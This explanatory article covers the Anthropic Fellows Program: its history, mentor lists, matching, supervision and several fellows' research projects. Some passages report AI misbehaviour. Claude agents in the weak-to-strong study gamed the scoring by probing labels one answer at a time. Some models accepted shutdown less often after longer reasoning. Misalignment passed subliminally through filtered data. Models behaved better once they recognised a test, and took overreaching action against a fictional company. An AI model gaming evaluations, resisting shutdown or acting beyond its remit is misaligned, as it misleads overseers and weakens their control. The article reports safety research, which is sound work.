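# Mentorship in the Anthropic Fellows Program and its ties to Anthropic's research teams

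## What is the Anthropic Fellows Program, and who are its mentors?

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people from outside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, to do AI research full-time for four months. Each fellow works under one or more mentors, mostly Anthropic researchers, who propose and guide projects. Fellows usually aim to produce a public result, such as a paper. The program began in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and has since expanded to other subjects.

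Fellows are not Anthropic employees. An outside firm employs them, under the arrangement Anthropic described in August 2025. Fellows can use shared workspaces in Berkeley and London, which mentors visit. Constellation, a Berkeley organisation, handles applications and interviews and runs the Berkeley workspace, according to a January 2026 Anthropic job posting. Applicants need to program well in Python but don't need a doctorate, publications or machine learning experience.

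### From outside collaborations to a standing program

When Anthropic launched the Fellows Program as a pilot in December 2024, it reported that its researchers had finished about a dozen projects with external collaborators in the past year, and that several of its staff had started out as collaborators. It gave three examples. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* is about whether a judge gets closer to the truth by listening to language models argue. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* is about cases where a model's written reasoning is not the real basis of its answer. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* is about using a model that handles both images and text to score another system's behaviour during training.

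In the footnotes to the announcement, Anthropic starred twelve papers that its mentors had produced with outside researchers. Several are about jailbreaks, ways of getting a model past its safeguards, and several more are about models that researchers deliberately made to misbehave. None of the twelve is listed under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, although Anthropic offered that subject in the pilot too. The practice of taking on outsiders seems to have developed mainly among the company's alignment researchers, which would fit with the program's later place in the company.

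Anthropic planned for the pilot to have 10 to 15 fellows, starting in March 2025 and staying six months. Each would be paid $2,100 a week and have a research budget of roughly $10,000 a month. Mentors were to suggest projects, hold weekly research meetings and talk with fellows over Slack. All projects had to use publicly available or open-source models, so fellows did not get access to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic hoped that every fellow would finish as first or joint first author of a safety paper.

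Anthropic then changed the length twice. For the cohort that started in October 2025, it offered about two months, with another four depending on "how well the collaboration is going", so a fellow could still stay for six months. It planned to decide on extensions in mid-December and to end the extended fellowships in the second half of April. In its January 2026 posting, Anthropic set the term at four months for everyone, with a possible extension, and that is still the standard.

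The program's growth has probably mattered more for mentors than the changes in its length. In September 2025, when Anthropic was hiring someone to lead the program from within its Alignment Science team, it ran two cohorts a year. In 2026 it recruited for cohorts starting in May and July, and another in late September or October, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. The next cohort starts in January 2027. Anthropic says the program has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

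Pay has risen as well. The weekly stipend was $3,850 by January 2026, and Anthropic is offering $4,615 in the economics and policy posting for January 2027, more than twice the pilot's rate. The computing budget has risen to about $15,000 a month.

### The research teams

Mentors come from several parts of the company, and three groups account for most of the safety and security work.

Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as its developers and users intend. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, some researchers develop methods and data for training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, while others test whether models stay that way in a broad range of circumstances and build safety measures in case they don't. The Alignment Science team, which studies how to steer, evaluate and oversee advanced systems, is part of Anthropic's alignment work. The Fellows Program's announcements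 appear on the team's blog.

The Interpretability team studies how language models work internally, which Anthropic's *Research* page describes as "a foundation for AI safety." Alignment researchers can learn a good deal from a model's answers alone, but interpretability researchers want to know which internal steps produced those answers, in the hope of making more precise corrections.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, the team stress-tests AI systems to find the full extent of their abilities, especially in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous operation. It also builds prototype defences and turns its findings into evidence that officials and companies can use. One recent project is an opt-in service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software. Even a well-aligned model could concern the team, because someone with bad intentions might use it.

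### From five safety topics to five workstreams

At launch Anthropic described five areas in which mentors would lead projects, and the descriptions hardly changed over the next year and a half:

- Scalable oversight is the search for ways to keep models helpful and honest once they are better than people at the task in question.
- Adversarial robustness and AI control covers methods for keeping a system safe in unfamiliar situations or when someone is trying to make it fail.
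- Model organisms are models in which researchers deliberately create a fault, such as deception, so that they can study how it arises. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice play a similar part.
- Model internals, or mechanistic interpretability, is the subject of the Interpretability team.
- AI welfare is about whether AI systems might have interests that matter morally, and what a developer should do if they might.

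Anthropic next advertised an AI Security program in January 2026, for people who wanted to use AI to defend code and infrastructure. Anthropic ran it in partnership with the safety program and asked applicants to choose one or the other.

By April the two were part of a larger program, which Anthropic announced it was expanding "across teams at Anthropic" because of its success. Anthropic divided the program into five workstreams, each with its own page: AI Safety, AI Security, ML Systems & Performance, Reinforcement Learning, and Economics & Societal Impacts. ML systems work is the engineering that lets large models train and run efficiently. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the behaviour that the trainer wants. Anthropic now considers candidates for all the workstreams by default. By September the Economics & Societal Impacts workstream had become the Anthropic Institute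 Fellows, which focuses on economics and policy, according to USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school. Fellows in this workstream have a workspace in San Francisco.

Anthropic changed its description of the program's purpose at about the same time. In the January safety posting, the purpose was to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". In the April version, it was to "foster AI research and engineering talent". The newer wording describes the whole program more accurately, since work on training efficiency or reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without making it safer. Readers can therefore no longer assume that an Anthropic fellow works on safety.

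Anthropic also offers a fellowship outside the five workstreams. The *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* posting, open until late October 2026, is for philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, lawyers and policy scholars. Fellows will spend four months from January 2027 testing and improving how Claude reasons in their fields. Unlike the fellows in the 2025 pilot, they will have access to Anthropic's internal evaluation tools.

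### Who is on the mentor lists

Anthropic has published lists of potential mentors for the safety program since the launch. A core group stays the same across these lists, while the other names change a fair amount.

| List | Names | Additions | Removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 14 | First list: Joe Benton, Kyle Fish, Evan Hubinger, Akbir Khan, Jan Leike, Samuel Marks, Nina Panickssery, Andi Peng, Ethan Perez, Fabien Roger, John Schulman, Mrinank Sharma, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, Alex Tamkin | |
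| August 2025 | 15 | Emmanuel Ameisen, Trenton Bricken, Collin Burns, Jack Lindsey, Sara Price | Fish, Peng, Schulman, Sharma |
| January 2026 | 15 | Sam Bowman, Nicholas Carlini, Fish (again), Logan Graham | Ameisen, Hubinger, Khan, Lindsey |
| April 2026 | 13 | None | Carlini, Leike |

Seven people are on all four lists: Benton, Marks, Panickssery, Perez, Roger, Sohl-Dickstein and Tamkin. By May 2026, Burns was off the safety list as well, and Carlini was listed under AI Security.

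Leike and Carlini were both still on the list in a March 2026 version of the posting, so their names came off around the time Anthropic split the program into workstreams. That split probably fully explains Carlini's departure from the list, since he was on both the safety and security lists in January and only the security list afterwards. No similar explanation is available for Leike or Burns, though the current program page still opens with Leike's endorsement.

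Anthropic calls the people on these lists "potential mentors", and in January 2026 it added "amongst others", so the lists don't show who mentored whom. In the January posting, Anthropic also credits six mentors on three past projects: Carlini and Alwin Peng on one, Marks and Owain Evans on another, and Ameisen and Lindsey on the third. Of the six, only Carlini and Marks are on that posting's list of potential mentors. Evans's absence is unsurprising because he is a researcher outside Anthropic. Ameisen and Lindsey were on the August 2025 list, but Alwin Peng is not on any of the four safety lists.

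Thirteen to fifteen people would have had a hard time supervising 200 fellows in under two years on top of their own research, even if some fellows shared projects, so a good part of the mentoring has presumably come from staff whose names applicants never saw in advance. The lists still show whom Anthropic wanted applicants to associate with the program, but the credit line on a finished paper is much better evidence that a particular person mentored a particular fellow.

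### What the mentors do at Anthropic

The Fellows lists give names without teams or titles. According to Anthropic's announcement of the Anthropic Residency, a related program for senior people (applications closed on November 22, 2026), Ethan Perez leads the Alignment Science team, Sara Price leads Alignment Training, and Evan Hubinger leads Alignment Stress-Testing. So at least three people who have been on the Fellows lists lead teams, and a fellow who works with one of them has a mentor with a say in what an Anthropic team does next.

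Samuel Marks is also a potential mentor for the Residency. He is one of the better documented mentors in the program because he appears on every safety list and is credited for a project on how models pass traits to one another through training data.

The program's pages give less information about Jan Leike and Jack Lindsey. Anthropic quotes Leike in support of the program without giving his position. Lindsey is credited on an interpretability project, the open-source release of tools for tracing a model's internal steps. That places his mentoring in interpretability, but the credit is for past work and doesn't establish his current post.

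Joe Benton, one of the seven constant names, has since left Anthropic. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), dated September 11, he wrote that he had left two weeks earlier and would soon join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI companies' systems. Hubinger had been his manager. Benton's reasons concerned the industry, not the Fellows Program. He thinks competition pushes every leading AI company to spend too little on safety, and that outsiders need to be able to see and check what the companies are doing.

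He left less than six weeks into the four-month cohort that began on July 20. If he had fellows in it, someone else would have needed to take over. Mentors are employees who can change jobs, so a list even a few months old can be wrong about who is available.

### The Residency

Anthropic describes the Residency, for which Perez, Price, Hubinger and Marks may be mentors, as an adaptation of the Fellows Program. It is for professors in quantitative fields, founders of technical companies and staff-level engineers who want to move into AI safety work, and it doesn't require a background in machine learning. Anthropic reasons that choosing the right questions and setting a research direction matter more as models become more capable, and that senior people from other fields are often already good at this.

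Residents stay for six weeks, three months or six months. Each works on a problem that Anthropic's researchers have outlined and matched to the resident's background, with regular one-on-one guidance from an Anthropic mentor. Residents earn the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, while fellows in the economics and policy workstream receive $4,615 a week, equivalent to about $240,000 a year. Anthropic prefers residents to work from its San Francisco offices. It gives them frontier models to work with, while fellows mostly use outside infrastructure.

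Before the Fellows Program, Anthropic posted a *Resident* role for people from other fields who wanted to become machine-learning researchers. It offered placements of six to twelve months and, like the Fellows Program, mentors from the company.

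## How are fellows matched with mentors, and who chooses the project?

People apply to the program through a form on Constellation's application portal and go through several rounds of tests and interviews. Those who are accepted then find a mentor by choosing a project that the mentor has proposed. Anthropic takes applications on a rolling basis and set October 18 as the deadline for the cohort that starts in January 2027.

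### Getting a place

Anthropic described the selection process in detail in August 2025. Applicants named references who could describe what they were like to work with, then took a 90-minute Python test, in which they wrote fairly simple code and reworked it as the requirements changed. Anthropic said that "most auto-screens are pretty bad" but thought this one was unusually good. Next came a 55-minute coding interview that involved no machine learning. The last round consisted of a 15-minute conversation about research ideas with a team lead from Alignment Science and a take-home research project, with five hours for the work and half an hour for a review. Anthropic also called the references. Successful applicants had a week to accept, or longer if they asked.

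Anthropic warned that the process might change, and it seems to have changed within weeks. Glassdoor's *AI Safety Fellow Interview* (2025) has reviews by four anonymous candidates. One, who took the test in September 2025, listed the later rounds as two 55-minute coding interviews, one in plain Python and one on working with language models, followed by the 15-minute research conversation, but didn't mention the take-home project. Another, writing in March 2026, said that recruiters checked references before sending out the test. A third scored above the stated requirement but didn't advance, perhaps because recruiters weighed the score together with the application and references, as they had told the September candidate they would. None of the four describes taking part in a later round, so their reviews are better evidence about the test than about the interviews.

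By January 2026 Anthropic was giving only an outline: an application and reference check, technical assessments and interviews, and a research discussion.

The September candidate's list includes three hours and twenty minutes of coding and fifteen minutes of research. Candidates who pass have shown that they can write good code quickly, but have had little chance to explain what they would like to study. This way of choosing people makes more sense if mentors supply the ideas than if fellows run their own projects.

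### From pitches to a project

Anthropic screens its researchers' project ideas before fellows see them. When it was hiring a program lead in 2025, the duties included collecting project proposals from researchers, getting feedback on them and coordinating the selection of the best. The lead would then match fellows with projects and mentors based on skills and interests.

Anthropic's current program page describes a more active role for fellows. Mentors "pitch" their ideas, and fellows "choose and shape their project in close collaboration with their mentors." The two descriptions are compatible, since a program lead can match people based on their preferences, but they leave it unclear who makes the final decision.

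For the October 2025 cohort, Anthropic planned to match fellows with mentors in the first week of the program, through several project discussion sessions and follow-up conversations. Even fellows starting full-time later had to keep several hours free for this. Fellows accepted their offers before the matching, so they joined without knowing who their mentor would be. Someone who applies mainly to work with a particular mentor on the published list may be matched with someone else.

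The *Anthropic* page of MATS, a separate program that trains AI safety researchers, describes in more detail how such matching can work. Ten of the eleven mentors in MATS's Anthropic group have also been on the Fellows Program's safety lists. Anthropic runs a pitch session at the start, and participants then have about a week to try out projects before they submit their preferences. They receive their assignments in the second week. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor, and other interested supervisors can join as co-mentors. Participants may also pitch their own projects.

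The Fellows Program probably works in much the same way, since it shares many of the mentors. But Anthropic hasn't said whether its fellows get a trial week or can pitch projects.

Anthropic also hasn't published how many fellows a mentor takes on at once, or what it does when several fellows want the same project. MATS participants submit preferences and then receive assignments, which suggests that some of them don't get their first choice. The same must sometimes happen in the Fellows Program, unless mentors can take everyone who asks or several fellows can share a project.

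### A week of supervision

For the pilot, Anthropic promised weekly research meetings and Slack conversations between mentors and fellows, and it has not said anything more specific since about how often they talk. It also planned a group Slack for all fellows and mentors, and regular chances for fellows to visit its San Francisco or London offices. Mentors now visit the fellows' workspaces as well.

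One mentor, Ethan Perez, who has been on every safety list, has described his way of working in much more detail. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024) includes the default rules he follows on most of the projects he supervises with people outside Anthropic. He published it about a year before the first fellows started, and his advice is for experimental work on language models, not interpretability. Other mentors may work quite differently.

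Under Perez's rules, each project has its own Slack channel. At the end of every full day of work, the researcher posts what they have done, what they will do next and what is holding them up. Perez tries to look at these updates but doesn't always answer, and he can take up to a week to reply to a message. They meet once a week, and the researcher presents results on slides, proposes next steps in order of priority and brings a list of questions. Perez mostly leaves the agenda to the researcher, who knows the project best.

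He suggests at least one more meeting a week with other collaborators, and asks for a one-to-one conversation every four weeks even if there is nothing specific to discuss. People can book extra time on his calendar whenever they like, and he thinks most of them book too little.

The pace between meetings is fast. Perez recommends that experiments take no more than about 16 hours, so that someone can run one overnight, check the results in the morning and have the next one ready by evening. His example of a collaborator doing really well is someone who discusses an idea with him one day and reports the next day whether it worked.

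On this pattern, a mentor might spend only an hour or two a week talking with a fellow who works forty hours. That can be enough, but a fellow who is stuck has to speak up. Someone Perez was supervising through Astra, a different fellowship, made the same point in a comment under his post. The commenter thought that Perez's collaborators there and in MATS underestimated how much it helped to tell him more than seemed necessary, and advised asking for more meetings. The commenter had reason to be polite about a current supervisor, but the advice suggests that the meetings were useful.

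Fellows can get help from people other than their mentors. In 2025, Anthropic was hiring a program lead who would manage some fellows directly when needed, help with research difficulties and coach fellows through problems with collaborators. The lead would also organise talks, question-and-answer sessions and social events.

### Employment, models and money

Fellows work for an outside employer, so they don't have the access to models and tools that Anthropic's employees have, even though Anthropic's researchers guide their work every week. The pilot limited fellows to open-source models and public APIs, which let any customer's program send text to a model and receive its answer. Anthropic had loosened this limit a little by January 2026, saying that fellows would "primarily" use outside infrastructure, which leaves room for exceptions.

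Under this restriction, a fellow can test how Claude behaves through a public API but can't look at the calculations that produced an answer. With an open model, the fellow can download it, examine its internal workings and retrain it. Fellows doing interpretability research therefore usually have to use an open model, even if their mentor spends the rest of the week studying Claude. Experiments that don't depend on anything private are also much easier for other researchers to repeat, and Anthropic wants fellows to produce public work.

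Each fellow has about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $60,000 over four months. In the pilot, the money was in a shared budget that also had to cover human data, which people are paid to write or label. The 2025 program lead was to track and approve the spending. Perez's advice would help keep costs down. He tells people to try an idea first by typing messages into a chat window, and to leave reinforcement learning until last because it takes longer and uses more computing power.

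Residents and conceptual reasoning fellows get better access, but Anthropic matches them to projects that suit their backgrounds and doesn't mention pitches. Both groups may therefore have less choice of project, although Anthropic also wants conceptual reasoning fellows to identify the important open problems in their own fields.

### Two months or four

Fellows need a project they can finish within the fellowship. This was demanding in 2025, when the fellowship lasted two months, with a possible extension of four more. Anthropic said an extension depended on "progress and performance", but the program lead had yet to work on the criteria for judging them.

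Perez estimates that writing a paper usually takes two to four weeks or more, and longer for people who haven't done it before. A fellow who spent the first week of a two-month fellowship on matching and the last month on writing would have had less than a month for research. Fellows needed something to show by the extension decision in mid-December, though not a finished paper, and that must have made slow or risky projects less attractive.

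By the same calculation, the four-month term leaves about twelve weeks for research. This probably gives fellows more freedom, even though those who would have earned the extension in 2025 now have a shorter fellowship by default. In January 2026 Anthropic gave no date or criteria for deciding on extensions.

### How much freedom does a fellow have?

Fellows have much more say over how to carry out a project than over what it is about. Mentors propose the ideas, staff choose among them in advance, and every project has to fit Anthropic's research priorities. Many of the ideas presumably come from the mentors' own work. For instance, according to MATS, Samuel Marks leads a group within Alignment Science that tries to oversee AI systems by checking for anything suspicious in how they arrive at their answers. One problem that interests the group is how to detect when a model is lying. A fellow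 working on that problem would have plenty of room to decide how to approach it, but would have a hard time pursuing a question that interested none of the mentors.

In August 2025, Anthropic was recruiting people who could carry out projects independently "while incorporating feedback on research direction." For the economics and policy workstream, it asks more bluntly for people who can take direction and don't need to pursue their own agenda.

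When judging potential collaborators, Perez gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly, 20% to driving the direction of the project, and the rest to clear communication and being good to work with. He splits the 20% equally between day-to-day decisions and larger questions about what is worth studying. For people new to research, he puts even more weight on execution, since he often sets the direction himself.

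However, he wants people to act without waiting for instructions. His ideal collaborator makes good decisions all week without him, then comes to the meeting with better next steps than he would have suggested. A fellow who managed this would in practice be running the project by the end, even though someone else had the original idea.

Starting from a mentor's idea seems to suit most fellows. They have only four months to learn a field, find an unanswered question and answer it, and a mentor can keep a newcomer from spending half that time on an idea that won't work. The arrangement is worse for experienced researchers who already know what they want to study. Perez lets people with two or more first-author papers work more independently, but in the Fellows Program even they would normally start from a mentor's idea.

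## What have mentors and fellows done together?

Papers from the program usually list fellows first and their mentors last, as most machine learning papers do with supervisors. A credit line may name the mentors or only mention the program. Outsiders rarely learn more about how mentors and fellows shared the work. One exception is a project that Ethan Perez supervised in 2025.

### Ethan Perez: reasoning for too long

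Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they generally do better when they write more. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where longer reasoning makes the models do worse. Inverse scaling means that performance falls as some resource grows, and researchers had already found tasks on which bigger models do worse than smaller ones. The team also reused safety questions from a 2022 paper that Perez led on testing how models behave.

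The simplest tasks involve counting. In Gema and colleagues' example, someone has an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a Navel. The question is how many fruits there are. The answer is two, and the riddle is only a distraction. To compare reasoning lengths, the team either asked for a set amount of reasoning or collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

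Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, got about 70% right in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, but it did badly on trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles such as the birthday paradox. It did better on these when the team added more distractions, probably because the distractions hid the resemblance.

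Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Giving the model a few examples with the real grades largely corrected this.

In one of the safety tests, the team asked models about being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%. This result deserves less weight than the counting one, because the team singled out this test for its clear pattern, and most of the 15 safety tests gave flat or noisy results. In its longer answers, Claude also often questioned whether its stated preference was real.

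A later paper, *Lost in the Noise* (2026), supports the finding about distraction. It also ranked answers by length, and found that when the prompt contained misleading material, longer reasoning went with lower accuracy on every benchmark tested. Without that material, accuracy fell with length on two benchmarks and rose on two others. Gema and colleagues had also found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so these results don't show that longer reasoning makes models worse in general.

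Six of the paper's fourteen authors were fellows, and they did very different amounts of the work. Aryo Gema, a PhD student at the University of Edinburgh, led the project, developed the tasks, ran most of the experiments and wrote most of the paper. Alexander Hägele and Runjin Chen ran some of the experiments on open models. Andy Arditi and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler each contributed ideas for one type of task, and Kit Fraser-Taliente gave feedback and helped with the writing. Perez "oversaw the project" and gave detailed guidance on its direction, experiments, results and writing. This can fairly be called mentoring, although the word "mentor" doesn't appear in the contribution statement.

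### Jan Leike: automating alignment research

Leike's part in his project is harder to establish. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in April 2026, describes the research as "partially done" in the program. The credit line doesn't identify the fellows or the mentors, so Leike's role as a mentor is an inference from his place as the last of five authors.

The subject is certainly his. Before joining Anthropic, Leike worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which is a way to study how people might supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model plays the part of the people and trains a stronger one. Researchers then measure how much of the stronger model's ability survives the poor teaching:

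PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

PGR stands for "performance gap recovered". A PGR of 0 means that the strong student model is no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means that it reaches the best possible score, which is what it achieves when it trains on correct answers.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a vague suggestion about where to start. The copies could run experiments and share findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

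That number should be read with some caution, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. On a maths task, one agent ignored the weak teacher and picked whichever answer was most common. The team disqualified entries like these but had not predicted the tricks.

A better test is whether the methods work elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, while the runner-up scored 0.75 on maths and made coding worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant improvement. Anthropic says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify that method as one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may not have been tested on Claude.

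The Sonnet trial used Anthropic's production training systems, which fellows can't normally access. Staff probably ran it, which may be one reason for the word "partially".

A fellow, Chen Yueh-Han, took the idea further in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents look for ways to train ten faults, including deception and flattery, out of small open models. For all ten faults, models trained with the leading method did better than the untrained models on a test the agents never saw.

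The team also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. These covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference. This is slightly awkward for a program in which mentors pitch the ideas, but it applies only to problems with a ready-made score.

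### Samuel Marks: subliminal learning

Anthropic credits the subliminal learning project to Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others, with Marks and Owain Evans among the mentors. Evans, who works outside Anthropic, may have had as much influence on the subject as Marks. He, Jan Betley, Anna Sztyber-Betley and others had already found that a model trained to write insecure code can start misbehaving in unrelated ways. Betley and Sztyber-Betley also co-wrote the subliminal learning paper, which is about another unexpected side effect of training.

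*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, "You love owls" and ask it to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, it might produce 654, 823, 571 and so on. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format. Then they train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. In many cases, the student then names the owl as its favourite animal much more frequently than it did before training.

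The size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25,800 lists of numbers and a teacher that favored cats. One student named the cat 87% of the time, but another student trained on the same data with a different method did so 3% of the time.

Anthropic reports that misalignment can pass between models in the same way as a harmless preference for owls or cats, even after careful filtering. This matters because developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and someone could read all of that text without finding anything wrong.

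According to Anthropic, the effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model. A likely explanation is that the instruction shifts the teacher's internal calculations, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student that starts with the same internal connections can imitate those choices by making a similar shift, and so picks up the liking for owls. In an unrelated model, the same numbers may have no connection with owls. An ordinary coded message in the numbers is a less likely explanation, because a different model should be able to learn that too.

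In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) found direct support for this explanation. They gave the teacher its preference by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity instead of instructing it. After training, the student's activity had moved in a similar direction, mostly in the same layers.

Other results complicate the original finding. Feng and colleagues observed weak transfer between different base models, so it is too strong to say that transfer happens only between models with the same base. Morgulis and Hewitt got a meaningful effect from the original type of instruction in just one of four open models, but their own method worked in all four.

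Researchers have also disagreed about whether subliminal learning depends on low-rank adaptation, a training method that uses less compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model. Nief and colleagues concluded that it did. Feng and colleagues traced part of that result to using one learning rate for add-ons of every size, and found that training the whole model on 500,000 examples can also produce the effect. Subliminal learning therefore seems real, but a developer could produce it or miss it through routine training choices.

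### Jack Lindsey: tracing circuits

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski spent their fellowship turning their mentors' method into software that anyone can use. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) attributes the method to earlier work by Emmanuel Ameisen, Lindsey and others, though Anthropic says on its program page that fellows introduced it. Anthropic released the software on May 29, 2025, less than three months after the first fellows were due to start.

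The method aims to show which internal steps led a model to its next word. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and individual numbers rarely have one clear meaning. So the software uses transcoders, extra models that imitate part of each layer with a much larger set of "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the Spanish language.

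For a given prompt, the software records the active features and the most likely next words, then calculates how much each feature directly affects later features and those words. This is normally difficult because the effect of one feature depends on what the rest of the model is doing. The software therefore holds certain parts fixed, including the attention pattern, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier word. The remaining effects are then simple enough to calculate exactly.

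The result is an attribution graph, a map with features as points and their effects as arrows. It is too dense to read at first, so the software removes the weaker points and arrows. The user then groups similar features and labels them by hand.

A graph is only a hypothesis, which researchers can test by changing some features and observing the effect. Hanna and colleagues asked Gemma 2, a small Google model, to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. They suppressed the Texas features, multiplying them by −4, and raised the California features to ten times their original value. The model's top answer changed from Austin, with a probability of 44%, to Sacramento, with 30%. If the model had simply memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state features should have made little difference.

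Lindsey's team had seen the same intermediate step in the models it studied, so the fellows reproduced one of their mentors' results as well as their method. In another test, the fellows suppressed the Spanish features while the model completed a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan. The model continued in English but incorrectly placed him on the Boston Celtics.

Because the attention pattern is fixed, the graphs can't show why the model drew on one word more than another. They include "error" points for whatever the transcoders failed to imitate, and a graph with many large errors explains little. Each graph covers a single prompt, and researchers don't yet know how to combine many of them into a general account of how a model does a task.

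Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits Hanna and Piotrowski with developing the library "with mentorship from" Ameisen and Lindsey. Decode Research, an outside group, connected the library to a website where people can make graphs without writing code. The mentors supplied the method, and the fellows trained many of the transcoders and got the software to handle models with 14 billion parameters, up from 2 billion in earlier open-source work.

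### Jack Lindsey: persona vectors

Lindsey has also worked with fellows on the personalities of language models. In May 2025 he mentored fellows who were searching for features linked to misaligned behaviour. They explain in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* that they dropped the project after learning of similar work at OpenAI, but published some early results.

The better-known persona vectors paper came out that summer. It deals with traits such as malice, excessive agreeableness and a tendency to make things up. Its first two authors, Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi, were also fellows on Perez's project, and Lindsey is the last author. VentureBeat described the paper as a study from the Fellows Program.

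A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to one trait. As The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* explains, researchers find it by comparing the model's activity when it shows the trait with its activity when it doesn't. They average each group and subtract:

persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

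Subtracting removes much of what the two groups share, such as the activity involved in writing fluent English. The process needs only a plain-language description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), so researchers don't have to collect examples by hand.

Without retraining the model, developers can strengthen the trait by adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activity, or weaken it by subtracting one. They can also monitor how far the activity points in the vector's direction, which could reveal an unwanted change in personality during a conversation or after further training. Other researchers have since made vectors for both ends of each of the "Big Five" personality traits and combined them to control several traits at once.

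Fellows continued this line of research in a later project that Anthropic ran through both MATS and the Fellows Program. Researchers mapped many possible personas in open models and located the usual helpful assistant among them. According to MATS, they found that models often drift away from the assistant persona when users are emotionally vulnerable or ask the models to reflect on their own workings. Keeping a model's activity within a fixed range along the direction associated with this persona made its behaviour more stable, including when users tried to get past its safeguards by giving it a different persona.

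## How does fellows' work enter Anthropic's research, models and staff?

The best documented example is Petri, a tool that came out of the program and that Anthropic uses to test every new Claude model. A test from another fellows' project, on models that resort to blackmail, shaped Claude's safety training. With other projects it is harder to tell whether Anthropic adopted the fellows' method or was already doing something similar.

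### Petri

To test how a model behaves in unusual situations, someone has to invent a scenario, write the fake emails and documents, run the model and read the results. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool to automate most of this work.

A researcher starts with a "seed instruction", a plain-language description of what to test, such as whether a model will try to avoid being shut down. A language model called the auditor then plans the test and simulates the target model's surroundings by writing the user's messages and inventing tools and their results. It can also rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise), and researchers read the most worrying transcripts themselves.

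In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5, but it often speculated that it was being tested, which makes its score hard to interpret. Models given broad powers inside a fictional company sometimes tried to report the company for wrongdoing, even when all it had done was put sugar in candy. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following familiar story patterns more than trying to prevent harm.

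Anthropic says that it developed Petri as part of the Fellows Program and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. No other method in this section comes with such a clear statement of use. However, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) credits the tool to both MATS and the Fellows Program. Anthropic's staff also had automated auditors before Petri came out and used them for the Claude 4 system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards. Petri 2.0 includes a filter for unrealistic scenes that is similar in design to one in Anthropic's internal tools, so ideas have also moved from staff to the public tool.

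Petri seems to play a supporting role in these assessments. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used it to compare an early version of the model with other developers' models, using 362 test conversations per model. For the final version, Anthropic reported internal metrics. A reference page called *Petri* describes version 2.0 as a smaller, public counterpart of the internal audit. Petri adds a comparison between companies that outsiders can repeat.

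A known weakness is that models often recognise a test and may behave better because of it. For version 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added the realism filter. Together, these changes led to a median 47% drop in signs that Claude models had noticed the test. Several models also took less initiative, but researchers who read the transcripts found that some had missed the opportunity to misbehave, so a better score can mean that the opportunity was harder to notice.

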